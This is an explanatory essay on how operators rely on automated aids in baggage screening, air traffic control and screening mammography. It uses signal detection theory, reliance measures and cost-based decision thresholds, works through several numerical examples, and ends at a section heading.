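# Operator reliance on automated tools where errors are costly: baggage screening, air traffic control and medical diagnosis

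## Three kinds of work and the aids that support them

In many jobs where an error can be fatal, a person uses an automated aid that sounds an alarm, marks part of an image, gives a score or recommends an action. The person, whom researchers call the operator, still makes the decision or carries it out. Because no aid is perfect, an operator who accepts all of its output will repeat its errors, and one who ignores it will miss dangers that only the aid would have caught. A central question in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is how much operators rely on these aids and how much they should.

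In airport baggage screening, air traffic control and the reading of medical scans, an operator looks at a display and decides whether a danger is present, while an aid supplies an answer to the same question. The danger is rare, and missing it usually does far more harm than a false alarm. But the three jobs differ greatly in pace and in how likely the operator is to find out which answer was right.

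### Baggage screening

When a cabin bag enters the scanner, its image appears on the screener's monitor. The screener looks for guns, knives and improvised bombs, and has seconds to decide whether to clear the bag or send it to secondary search, where a second officer swabs it for traces of explosive or opens it by hand. A bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and a charge, connected by wires, and screeners can learn to recognize these parts. Explosive material without them is much harder to spot because it often looks like a harmless organic mass, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss center for security research.

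Older machines show the bag from one or two fixed angles. Computed tomography (CT), also used in hospitals, produces a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate. According to the TSA, the agency that runs American checkpoints, rotating the image adds a few seconds and a bag search takes a few minutes (TSA, 2024).

Real bombs almost never appear in baggage, so nearly every bomb a screener finds in a career is a test. Airports run these tests to keep screeners alert and to measure their performance. Software adds stored pictures of weapons to the images of real bags, a practice called threat image projection, and inspectors carry dummy devices through the checkpoint. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2 percent of images contain an explosive, real or simulated.

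A missed bomb could kill everyone on an aircraft. A needless search delays one passenger by only a few minutes and slows the line, but these delays add up over many searches. TSA typically screened about 2.5 million people a day before the summer of 2024. If each carried one bag and an aid sent a fifth of those bags to search, officers would have to examine half a million bags a day.

Screeners learn of some mistakes much more reliably than others. The projection software alerts them at once when they miss a test image, and they find out within minutes if a search was unnecessary. When a screener misses a real knife, the passenger usually leaves the airport with it and the screener never finds out.

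The main aid in baggage screening is automated explosives detection. In 1990 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, to develop such equipment. The agency certified the first machine, a CT scanner for checked bags called the CTX-5000, in December 1994, according to Deseret News' *Explosives Tracker Certified* (1994). The National Academies date the first installation under the nationwide American program to January 1997. Similar software now runs on scanners for cabin bags and draws a red frame around suspect material. Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers’ luggage* reported that in the United States in April 2024 the frames marked only explosives, so officers had to find guns and knives themselves.

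### Air traffic control

A radar controller watches a display on which each aircraft has a data block, a tag showing its callsign, altitude and speed. The controller must keep aircraft apart by a fixed minimum, for example 5 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. When two aircraft at the same altitude are converging, the controller has to notice, decide which one to turn or climb, give the instruction by radio, listen for the pilot to repeat it correctly and then check on the display that the aircraft follows it. The controller does this while exchanging calls with other crews on the same frequency. Reception is often poor, and when two pilots transmit at once, they block each other's messages.

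Air traffic controllers routinely sort out converging traffic, but it is extremely rare for two aircraft to be about to collide or for one to be about to hit the ground. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without clearance, give a rough measure of that rarity. The FAA counted about 1,115 in the year to September 2024 and placed seven of them in its two most serious categories, according to Aero Corner's *The FAA’s Surface Awareness Initiative Reaches Its 100th Airport*. The agency oversees more than 44,000 flights a day, according to Lesley Kennedy on History.com, so there was about one serious incursion for every 2.3 million flights.

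The time available ranges from several minutes to almost none. Two small Cessnas collided near El Cajon, California, in February 2006, killing all three people aboard. An automated alert had begun about 40 seconds before impact, but no controller warned either pilot, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2006), a letter from the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents.

In air traffic control, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary turn, climb or abandoned landing. The maneuver burns fuel and takes up radio time, and in crowded airspace it can send an aircraft toward a third one. A controller who lets two aircraft get too close sees the error on the display at once, but seldom learns for certain that an instruction was unnecessary, because nobody can watch the path the aircraft would otherwise have flown.

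Two of the aids are half a century old. By January 1976 the FAA had a conflict alert running at all 20 centers that handle cruising traffic over the contiguous United States. It projected flight paths two minutes ahead and flashed the data blocks of any two aircraft that would come too close. That November the agency commissioned the first minimum safe altitude warning, at Los Angeles, to detect aircraft descending toward terrain.

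According to the NTSB, the altitude warning software used in 2006 at facilities handling traffic near airports divided the land into squares 2 nautical miles wide, each with a minimum altitude. It raised an alert when an aircraft was within 500 feet of that minimum, or when its path would bring it within 300 feet in the next 30 seconds. The letters "LA", for low altitude, flashed above the aircraft's data block and a tone sounded, typically for five seconds. Centers that handled cruising traffic had the flashing display but no sound.

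Tower controllers, who look after the runways, use a separate aid called ASDE-X. It combines several sensors to show aircraft and vehicles on the ground, and gives visible and audible alerts of possible collisions. The first one went into operation at Milwaukee in June 2003, and the FAA went on to install it at 35 airports, according to International Airport Review's *FAA completes rollout of ASDE-X to 35 airports*.

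These systems mostly back up a person who is already watching. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, studied 370 incident reports that working controllers had filed between 2015 and 2020. According to the reports, controllers had usually noticed and responded to a developing problem before any signal went off. Because reporting was voluntary, the reports cover only events that somebody thought worth reporting, and they cannot be used to estimate how often controllers act before a signal on ordinary days.

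### Screening mammography

A screening mammogram is an x-ray examination of the breasts of a woman without symptoms. The radiologist often reads it after she has gone home, compares it with her earlier images, and then calls it clear or recalls her for more imaging. The most common method in the United States is now digital breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices instead of a flat image. The pressure on the radiologist comes from the number of examinations still waiting, rather than from a moving belt or converging aircraft.

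The outcomes are unusually well documented because researchers can match the readings against cancer registries. Onega, Kerlikowske, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* for 458,175 tomosynthesis examinations that American radiologists read between 2011 and 2018. Cancer was present in 3,018, or 6.6 per thousand. The radiologists recalled 38,203 women, of whom 2,638 had cancer and 35,565 did not. They cleared 380 examinations of women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

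A missed cancer is diagnosed later, which means harsher treatment and sometimes an avoidable death. The harm is less certain than in a collision, since some tumors grow slowly and may still be found in time at the next examination. A false alarm leads to more imaging, some anxious weeks and, for a minority, a biopsy. Of the 6,490 biopsies that followed these examinations, 4,187 led to no cancer diagnosis.

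The follow-up imaging usually shows within weeks that a recall was unnecessary. A missed cancer may be found months later, quite possibly at another hospital, and some registries take up to three years to complete their records. A radiologist may therefore learn of a miss long after forgetting the image, or not at all. Even the figure of 380 leaves out any tumor that took more than a year to be detected.

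Computer-aided detection came into use in 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved ImageChecker. The software marks spots that resemble a mass or a cluster of calcium specks. Radiologists were supposed to read the images unaided before switching the marks on. Many newer programs also score individual findings or the whole examination.

### What the aids do

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed sorting automated systems by which of four stages of a task they perform: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A machine can take over any of these stages, wholly or in part, and leave the others to a person. An aid may highlight where to look, identify what is there, recommend a response or carry it out.

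Computer-aided detection in mammography mainly supports the first stage. It marks spots for the radiologist to examine without identifying what they are. The red frame on a baggage image also directs attention, though the boundary between stages is less clear here because the software has to classify the material before it can draw the frame. The conflict alert in air traffic control supports analysis. It uses positions and speeds the controller can already see to predict where the aircraft will be, but it does not suggest how to avoid the conflict.

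The clearest case of an aid that recommends an action is in the cockpit. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. All American commercial carriers had it by 1993, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). The operator in this case is the pilot, and the controller may not know what TCAS has recommended. ASDE-X can also recommend an action on the ground. One controller's report collected by Ruskin and colleagues describes an alarm that named a runway and called for a go-around, the order to abandon a landing.

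In baggage screening, the stage of automation depends little on the detection software. Some countries let the screener look at the area the software has framed and decide whether to clear the bag. In most countries, CASRA reports, the machine automatically sends every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary search. Both arrangements can use the same algorithm, but only the first lets a screener who doubts an alarm dismiss it.

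### Hits, misses and the effect of rarity

All of these aids make errors, and signal detection theory provides terms for describing them. A danger is either present or absent, and the aid either raises an alarm or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The table below uses invented counts for 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain something dangerous.

| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
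|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 90 hits | 990 false alarms | 1,080 |
| Aid stays silent | 10 misses | 8,910 correct rejections | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The table's columns show that the aid catches 90 percent of the dangerous bags (its hit rate) and wrongly flags only 10 percent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). But the screener knows only which row a bag is in, that is, whether the aid flagged it. In the top row, just 90 of the 1,080 alarms are true, or one in twelve, a share called the positive predictive value. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged bags are dangerous, about one in 890.

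The gap between the column and the row comes from prevalence, the share of all cases in which the danger is present. Writing *p* for prevalence, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

positive predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Here *p* is 1 percent. With the same aid, half of the alarms would be true if *p* were 10 percent, and fewer than 1 in 100 if it were one in a thousand. An operator therefore cannot judge how likely an alarm is to be true from the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate alone.

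The hit rate (*H*) and the false-alarm rate (*F*) depend on sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the aid, or a person, tells dangerous cases from harmless ones. The usual formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For the invented aid, *d′* is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56, while guessing gives zero. The threshold is the amount of evidence required before saying that danger is present. Lowering it without improving the aid might raise hits from 90 to 97, but false alarms would climb from 990 to about 2,450. Where the threshold should lie depends on how serious the consequences of each kind of error are.

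Medical papers use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the hit rate, or the share of real cases found. The radiologists whom Onega and colleagues studied had a sensitivity of 87.4 percent and flagged 7.8 percent of the women without cancer. Their *d′* is therefore also about 2.56, with a slightly stricter threshold than the invented aid's. The middle half of radiologists recalled between 6.4 and 10.3 percent of women. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, whose figures were updated in April 2026, more than a quarter of tomosynthesis readers still fell outside the accepted range for recalls. Differences in skill and patients explain part of this spread, but some radiologists may recall more women simply because they need less evidence to do so.

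A cleaner example is an experiment, described in CASRA's newsletter, in which airport screeners worked with simulated explosives detection. One version of the aid had a hit rate of 86 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and another had rates of 60 and 5 percent. Both had a *d′* of about 1.9, so they differed almost entirely in their threshold. Their positive predictive values were 0.3 and 0.5 in the experiment, where, judging from the rates, roughly one image in twelve contained an explosive. At the 1 to 2 percent that CASRA gives for real checkpoints, the values would be only about 0.04 to 0.08 and 0.11 to 0.20. An alarm can therefore be far more likely to be correct in an experiment with frequent targets than at work.

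Mammography also produces many false alarms. In the American registries, 6.9 percent of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, even though specialists read the images. For air traffic control, Ruskin and colleagues cite a 2008 estimate that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of altitude warnings in cruising airspace required no action from the controller. Nearer to airports, the shares were 44 and 61 percent. In many of these cases, the software had correctly detected that an aircraft had crossed the set limit, but the controller had already dealt with it or the pilot was about to level off as planned. These are nuisance alerts rather than strictly false alarms, because they are correct by the system's rules but of no use to the person who receives them.

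The three kinds of work compare as follows.

| | Baggage screening | Air traffic control | Screening mammography |
|---|---|---|---|
| How rare the danger is | Explosives in 1–2% of images, nearly all of them tests | About one serious runway incursion per 2.3 million US flights | Cancer in 6.6 of 1,000 examinations |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | No immediate deadline |
| Cost of a miss | Possible loss of an aircraft | Collision or crash into terrain | Later diagnosis, sometimes death |
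| Cost of a false alarm | A search of a few minutes, a slower line | Needless maneuver, extra workload | More imaging, anxiety, sometimes a biopsy |
| When the operator learns of a miss | At once for a test image; otherwise often never | Usually at once | Months or years later, or never |
| When the operator learns of a false alarm | Within minutes | Seldom for certain | Usually within weeks |
| Main aids | Explosives detection (certified 1994, US rollout 1997) | Conflict alert and altitude warning (1976), ASDE-X (2003) | Computer-aided detection (1998) |
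| What the aids do | Direct attention, or divert the bag automatically | Judge that a conflict is coming; some recommend a response | Direct attention; newer ones also give a score |

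## What it means to rely on an aid

An operator relies on an aid when its output settles or shifts the operator's decision. The test is what the operator would have done if the output had been different. A radiologist who recalls a woman whose mammogram the software has marked agrees with the software but may not have relied on it, because the tumor may have been obvious without the mark. The radiologist relied on the mark only if he or she would otherwise have cleared the woman.

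Reliance can also be partial. A mark may make a radiologist more suspicious, or prompt a longer look at one corner of the image, without changing the decision. Researchers often treat reliance as all or nothing because that is easier to count. Lee and See (2004) do so in their review, *Trust in automation*, while acknowledging that it is a simplification.

### Trust, agreement and use

Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. They define trust as the operator's expectation that the aid will help when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, and trust shapes what the operator intends to do, but the operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, a controller may trust an aid but have no time to consult it. People may also have to rely on a system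 they trust little, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. Recording people's decisions is therefore a better way to measure reliance than giving them a questionnaire about trust.

Even a long record of agreement between an operator and an aid does not show that the operator relies on it. Suppose a radiologist and an aid each classify 95 percent of mammograms correctly and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on about 90 percent of the images even if the radiologist never saw the aid's output.

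Use is also different from reliance. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines use as the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. A radiologist who switches on the aid's marks, examines the whole image as carefully as before and dismisses every mark is using the aid without relying on it.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

An alarm system gives the operator information even when no alarm sounds, since silence suggests that all is well. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished between how people respond to an alarm and how they respond to silence. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), he had students perform a visual detection task with an on-or-off warning. They partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. The results suggested to him that people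 might trust an alarm and its absence to different degrees, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

Compliance is taking the recommended action when the alarm sounds. A screener complies by sending a bag that the aid has framed in red to secondary search. The other response is taking no precaution because the aid has raised no alarm, as when a screener glances at an unframed bag and lets it through. Meyer called this "reliance", but "reliance on silence" is clearer because "reliance" also has the general meaning given above.

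One operator can be high on one and low on the other, often for good reason. With the invented baggage aid described earlier, only one alarm in twelve was true, but only one unflagged bag in 890 was dangerous. A screener who knew these figures would doubt any single alarm and feel fairly safe about silence. Lowering the threshold so that the aid caught 97 of the 100 dangerous bags would widen the gap. About one alarm in 26 would then be true, and about one unflagged bag in 2,500 would be dangerous. (Whether to open the bag anyway depends on what a missed bomb would cost.)

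Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested two alert thresholds on student pilots. The students had to hold a cursor on a target, much as a pilot holds a course, while an imperfect alert helped them watch for converging aircraft. Lowering the threshold reduced the share of alarms that were correct from 78 to 72 percent and raised the share of silences that were correct from 71 to 82 percent. As false alarms became more common, the students complied less with the alarms but held the cursor better. The improvement with the cursor would be expected if they were leaving more of the watching to the aid while it was silent. However, about half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, so its alarms were true far more often than a real system's would be.

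### Misuse, disuse and abuse

None of these terms implies that the operator has done anything wrong. To describe the failures, Parasuraman and Riley add three terms to "use". Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor the automation too little or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without proper regard for how people will then perform, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do.

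Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse from outside the three jobs. After a navigation system malfunctioned, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A rule that screeners must open every flagged bag could become abuse if managers adopted it without asking how many bags the aid would flag and how carefully tired officers would search them.

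Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong warning or instruction from the aid without checking it against other information, or even when that information contradicts it. In an omission error, the operator fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. With a simple alarm, commission errors come from complying with false alarms, and omission errors come from relying on the alarm's silence when it has missed a problem.

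These definitions come from Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. The report also describes an experiment that produced both errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, tracking a target and responding to events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

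Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Skitka counted an omission error only when a student did not respond at all, because even a wrong response showed that the student had noticed something. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84. They also underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Their over-reliance on an aid they underrated is hard to explain if reliance simply follows trust.

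### How researchers measure reliance

Skitka could easily identify commission errors because the students had gauges that were never wrong. Radiologists have no such gauge. To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers usually have participants judge a case alone, see the aid's advice and then give a final answer. For a yes-or-no judgement, the first judgement and the advice can combine in four ways.

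| First judgement | Aid's advice | If the operator keeps the first judgement | If the operator changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the aid |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Nothing can be inferred | Rare; the operator rejects an answer both had right |
| Wrong | Wrong | Nothing can be inferred | Rare; the operator corrects an error both had made |

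Only the first two rows are informative about reliance. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that when the operator and the aid agree from the start, an unchanged answer may reflect the advice or simply the operator's own judgement. They use two scores proposed by an earlier group of researchers. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first row in which the operator changes to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in the second row in which the operator keeps the right answer. An ideal operator would score 1 on both.

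An invented example shows why two scores are needed. Two radiologists read 200 mammograms each, and each disagrees with the aid on 30. The aid is right on 20 of those and the radiologist on the other 10.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the aid's answer when the aid is right | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Changes to the aid's answer when the aid is wrong | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
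| Total changes | 15 | 15 |
| Final agreement with the aid | 185 of 200 | 185 of 200 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.7 | 0 |
| Net effect on correct answers | 9 more | 5 fewer |

The two radiologists change their minds equally often and end up agreeing with the aid equally often, but the aid helps one and harms the other. Raees and Papangelis found eight studies that reported how often people agreed with the aid and eight that reported how often they switched their answers. They point out that neither rate shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

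Researchers don't agree on what "over-reliance" means. About half of the 22 studies used an older method that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The newer method excludes those cases, so the same decisions can yield two quite different rates of over-reliance.

Asking for a first judgement does not fully solve the problem, because advice on earlier cases may already have influenced it. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 members of the public used an aid to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the aid had learned from data with too many dengue cases, which made it harder for participants to tell when to rely on it. The researchers also noticed that repeated exposure to the aid could affect people's judgements before they saw its advice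 on the next patient, so they tracked how first judgements changed during the experiment. A score that compares only the answers before and after advice would miss this influence.

Reliance on silence is harder to observe, since it consists in not doing something. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a gauge to monitor and a separate tracking task that needed constant attention. If a student tracked poorly while no alarm was sounding, the researchers inferred that the student was watching the gauge instead of leaving it to the aid. (By this measure, frequent false alarms weakened reliance on silence as well as compliance, so the two are not fully independent.)

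Their results also show that people can often agree with an aid without relying on it. One group had an aid that missed 32 of 40 failures. When the aid was silent, these students agreed with it 82 percent of the time if nothing was wrong, but only 5 percent of the time if there was a failure. They were evidently reading the gauge themselves and agreeing with the aid when they also found nothing wrong.

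Twenty of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used lay participants with no professional stake in the task, and seven used simulated AI instead of a working system. The reliance scores are based on whether the answer turned out to be right, so a radiologist who sensibly follows a strong aid on an ambiguous image counts as over-relying if the aid is wrong. They also give a missed cancer the same weight as a needless recall.

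The output of a language model, a newer kind of aid, can be partly correct, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. If a model drafted a radiology report with nine true statements and one false one, and a doctor signed it, the case would fit none of the four rows.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A radiologist opens an examination with the aid's marks already showing. She studies a marked faint mass and decides it is suspicious, a judgement she believes is independent. She may have found the mass without the mark, but nobody can tell from this one examination because she made no judgement before seeing the mark. Researchers can only estimate the marks' effect on her decisions over many examinations, for example by comparing her decisions on similar images with and without marks, or by checking how often she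 accepts incorrect marks.

Eye tracking can help a little. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it in an AI-assisted monitoring task because results alone may not show whether people checked the aid's messages. In mammography, it could show whether the radiologist looked at the mass before or after she looked at the mark, but not what she would have decided without the mark. Having her read the image unaided first, as radiologists were supposed to do with ImageChecker, produces a first judgement. But if she reads less carefully because she knows the marks are coming, she is already relying on the aid.

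A controller who turns an aircraft before the conflict alert sounds has not complied with the alert, even if the alert calls for the same turn. The incident reports that Ruskin and colleagues collected suggest that this is common, but it is easy to misclassify from a computer log. The controller may seem to have complied if the log shows the alert and the turn close together, or to have overridden the alert if no new instruction follows it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know when the controller noticed the conflict, and the time of the radio call shows only that it was no later than that.

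When screeners must open every flagged bag, their compliance doesn't show that they trust the aid or agree with it, because the airport or the government has decided to rely on it. Screeners still control how thoroughly they search, and one who expects another false alarm may do little more than lift the top layer of clothes. They also use their own judgement on unflagged bags. If the software detects only explosives, the lack of a flag is no evidence about guns or knives, so a screener who hurries through a bag because it wasn't flagged is relying on the aid to rule out weapons it doesn't detect.

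## How the cost of an error should affect the response to advice

A screener can be right to search a bag that is almost certainly harmless. If missing a bomb would be a million times worse than searching a bag for nothing, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bomb is reason enough to search. To decide whether to follow an aid, an operator therefore needs to know how likely the danger is, given the aid's output and any other evidence, and how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Signal detection theory combines the two in one formula.

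### The optimal threshold

Suppose a screener has examined an image and must either search the bag or clear it. If the bag is dangerous, a search gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is harmless, a search gives up the value of a correct rejection and incurs the cost of a false alarm. On average, searching is better when

(probability of danger) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

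is greater than

(probability of no danger) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm).

The probability of danger depends on the prevalence, *p*, and on the evidence in the image. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more often an image like this one comes from a dangerous bag than from a harmless one. If a certain shape appears in 18 percent of dangerous bags and 2 percent of harmless ones, seeing it is evidence of 9 to 1 for danger. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds of danger before looking by this ratio gives the odds afterward. It follows that the screener should search when the likelihood ratio is greater than

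β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this threshold in 1954 for electronic signals, according to *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000). The first fraction raises the threshold when the danger is rare, and the second lowers it when a miss is costly. The paper gives the example of technicians checking aircraft wings for cracks, where the two fractions have opposite effects on the threshold. A missed crack could kill passengers, which is a reason to report one on slight evidence, but cracks are so rare that doing so would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

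The formula becomes simpler if we define the cost of a miss as how much worse a miss is than a hit, and the cost of a false alarm as how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection. The second fraction is then 1/*R*, where the cost ratio *R* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The screener should search whenever the odds of danger, given all the evidence, are better than 1 to *R*.

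Any threshold implies a cost ratio. A radiologist who acts on every probability of cancer above 5 percent treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 2 percent raises the ratio to 49. In an illustration by Swets and colleagues, that change raises the hit rate from 80 to 95 percent and the false-alarm rate from 20 to 50 percent.

The threshold with the lowest expected cost is usually not the one that gives the most correct answers. If one bag in 10,000 is dangerous, a screener who clears everything is right 99.99 percent of the time but misses every dangerous bag. In an example from *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), a paper on inspecting structures without damaging them, the cost-minimizing threshold had an expected cost of about €1.4 million, compared with about €1.9 million for a threshold chosen by another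 rule.

### One threshold after an alarm, another after silence

An aid's output changes the odds of danger before the operator considers their own evidence. After an alarm, the operator should start from the alarm's positive predictive value instead of the prevalence. If there is no alarm, they should start from the much smaller share of unflagged cases that are dangerous. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled the operator and the aid as two detectors that receive noisy and partly overlapping information. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, credit Robinson and Sorkin (1985) with the idea that the operator's threshold should depend on what the aid has indicated.

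With *H* for the aid's hit rate and *F* for its false-alarm rate, the two thresholds are

after an alarm: β = [(1 − *p*) / (*pR*)] × [*F* / *H*]

after silence: β = [(1 − *p*) / (*pR*)] × [(1 − *F*) / (1 − *H*)].

Any useful aid flags dangerous cases more often than harmless ones, so the threshold is lower after an alarm than after no alarm. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the ratio of the two thresholds depends only on the quality of the aid. Dividing one formula by the other shows this, because *p* and *R* cancel out. If a miss becomes twice as costly, both thresholds fall by half. The screener should then be more willing to search both flagged and unflagged bags, but has no reason to give the aid more weight than before.

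### A worked example

Suppose that only one bag in 10,000 is dangerous, instead of one in 100, and that the invented aid described earlier still flags 90 percent of dangerous bags and 10 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 bags, the counts would be as follows.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 9,999 | 1 to 1,111 |
| Silence | 1 | 89,991 | about 1 to 90,000 |
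| All bags | 10 | 99,990 | about 1 to 10,000 |

When a screener has no evidence except the aid's output, an alarm does not justify a search if the cost ratio is below 1,111, because the searches would cost more than missing the bombs they would find. Between 1,111 and about 90,000, the screener should search the bags the aid flags and clear the others. Above 90,000, the screener should search every bag, whatever the aid's output.

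At a cost ratio of 10,000, one missed bomb costs as much as 10,000 needless searches. Clearing every bag would then cost as much as 100,000 needless searches, and searching every bag about the same. Following the aid would cost about 20,000, from one missed bomb and 9,999 false alarms. Following the aid is therefore by far the best of the three policies, even though more than 99.9 percent of its alarms are false.

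Screeners also have their own evidence from the image. At a cost ratio of 10,000, the threshold after an alarm is 1,111/10,000, or about one-ninth, so a screener needs evidence of at least 9 to 1 that the bag is harmless to override the alarm. When there is no alarm, the threshold is 9, so overriding the aid takes evidence of at least 9 to 1 that the bag is dangerous. The two figures match only because 10,000 is about nine times 1,111 and one-ninth of 90,000. Other cost ratios make one kind of override easier and the other harder.

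| Cost ratio | Search a flagged bag | Search an unflagged bag |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | only on evidence above 2.2 to 1 for danger | only on evidence above 180 to 1 for danger |
| 2,000 | unless evidence exceeds 1.8 to 1 for harmless | only on evidence above 45 to 1 for danger |
| 10,000 | unless evidence exceeds 9 to 1 for harmless | only on evidence above 9 to 1 for danger |
| 50,000 | unless evidence exceeds 45 to 1 for harmless | only on evidence above 1.8 to 1 for danger |
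| 200,000 | unless evidence exceeds 180 to 1 for harmless | unless evidence exceeds 2.2 to 1 for harmless |

Evidence of 9 to 1 can be common. If a screener is exactly as sensitive as the aid, with a *d′* of 2.56, and makes errors unrelated to the aid's, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions about two-thirds of harmless bags would look harmless enough to override an alarm. Fewer than 2 percent of dangerous bags would. By applying the two thresholds, screener and aid together would find 95 percent of dangerous bags and search 5 percent of harmless ones, while either alone would find 90 percent and search 10 percent. The cost would fall from about 20,000 searches to 9,600. A screener who dismisses most alarms may therefore be using the aid very well.

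An operator and an aid gain much less from working together when one is clearly better than the other. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an operator and an aid with a *d′* of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together, but an operator at 1 and an aid at 2 can reach only 2.06. The pair can even do worse than its better member would alone if the operator gives a poor aid too much weight or an excellent aid too little.

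### Paying for a check

Besides clearing or searching the bag, the screener can often take a second look first, such as by rotating a CT image for a few seconds. Suppose this second look costs a tenth as much as a search, clears 80 percent of harmless bags, and wrongly clears 1 percent of dangerous ones. The table gives the expected cost per bag, measured in needless searches, if the screener has no other evidence.

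| Cost ratio and aid's output | Clear at once | Look again, search if still suspicious | Search at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, alarm | 9.0 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| 10,000, silence | 0.11 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 50,000, silence | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 200,000, alarm | 180 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

At a ratio of 10,000, the screener should take a second look only at flagged bags. At 50,000, the screener should take a second look at unflagged bags too. At 200,000, the screener should search a flagged bag straight away, because the 1 percent chance of wrongly clearing a bomb costs more than the saved searches. A check is worthwhile only if one of its possible results would change the decision and the expected saving is greater than the cost of the check.

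Even a good check can leave most of the remaining positives false. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening at a company where about 3 in 1,000 employees had the virus. Laboratories followed a positive screening test with a more expensive confirmatory test, but an employee who tested positive on both still had only a 13 percent chance of being infected. Each step in a series therefore needs its own threshold. In mammography, a suspicion strong enough to justify more imaging may be much too weak to justify a biopsy.

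Waiting can also serve as a check. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the design of ACAS X, the intended successor to the cockpit system TCAS. A computer works backward from a possible collision and finds the action with the lowest expected cost at each earlier moment. When two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, that action is sometimes to delay the alert until it becomes clearer which will pass above the other, because an early alert might be unnecessary or might send the pilot the wrong way. But the alert must still leave the pilot time to respond. In a simplified version in which pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, an alert in the last five seconds is useless. A controller who waits to see whether a conflict resolves itself faces the same limit and must also allow time for a radio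 call.

### Why designers set aids to alarm often

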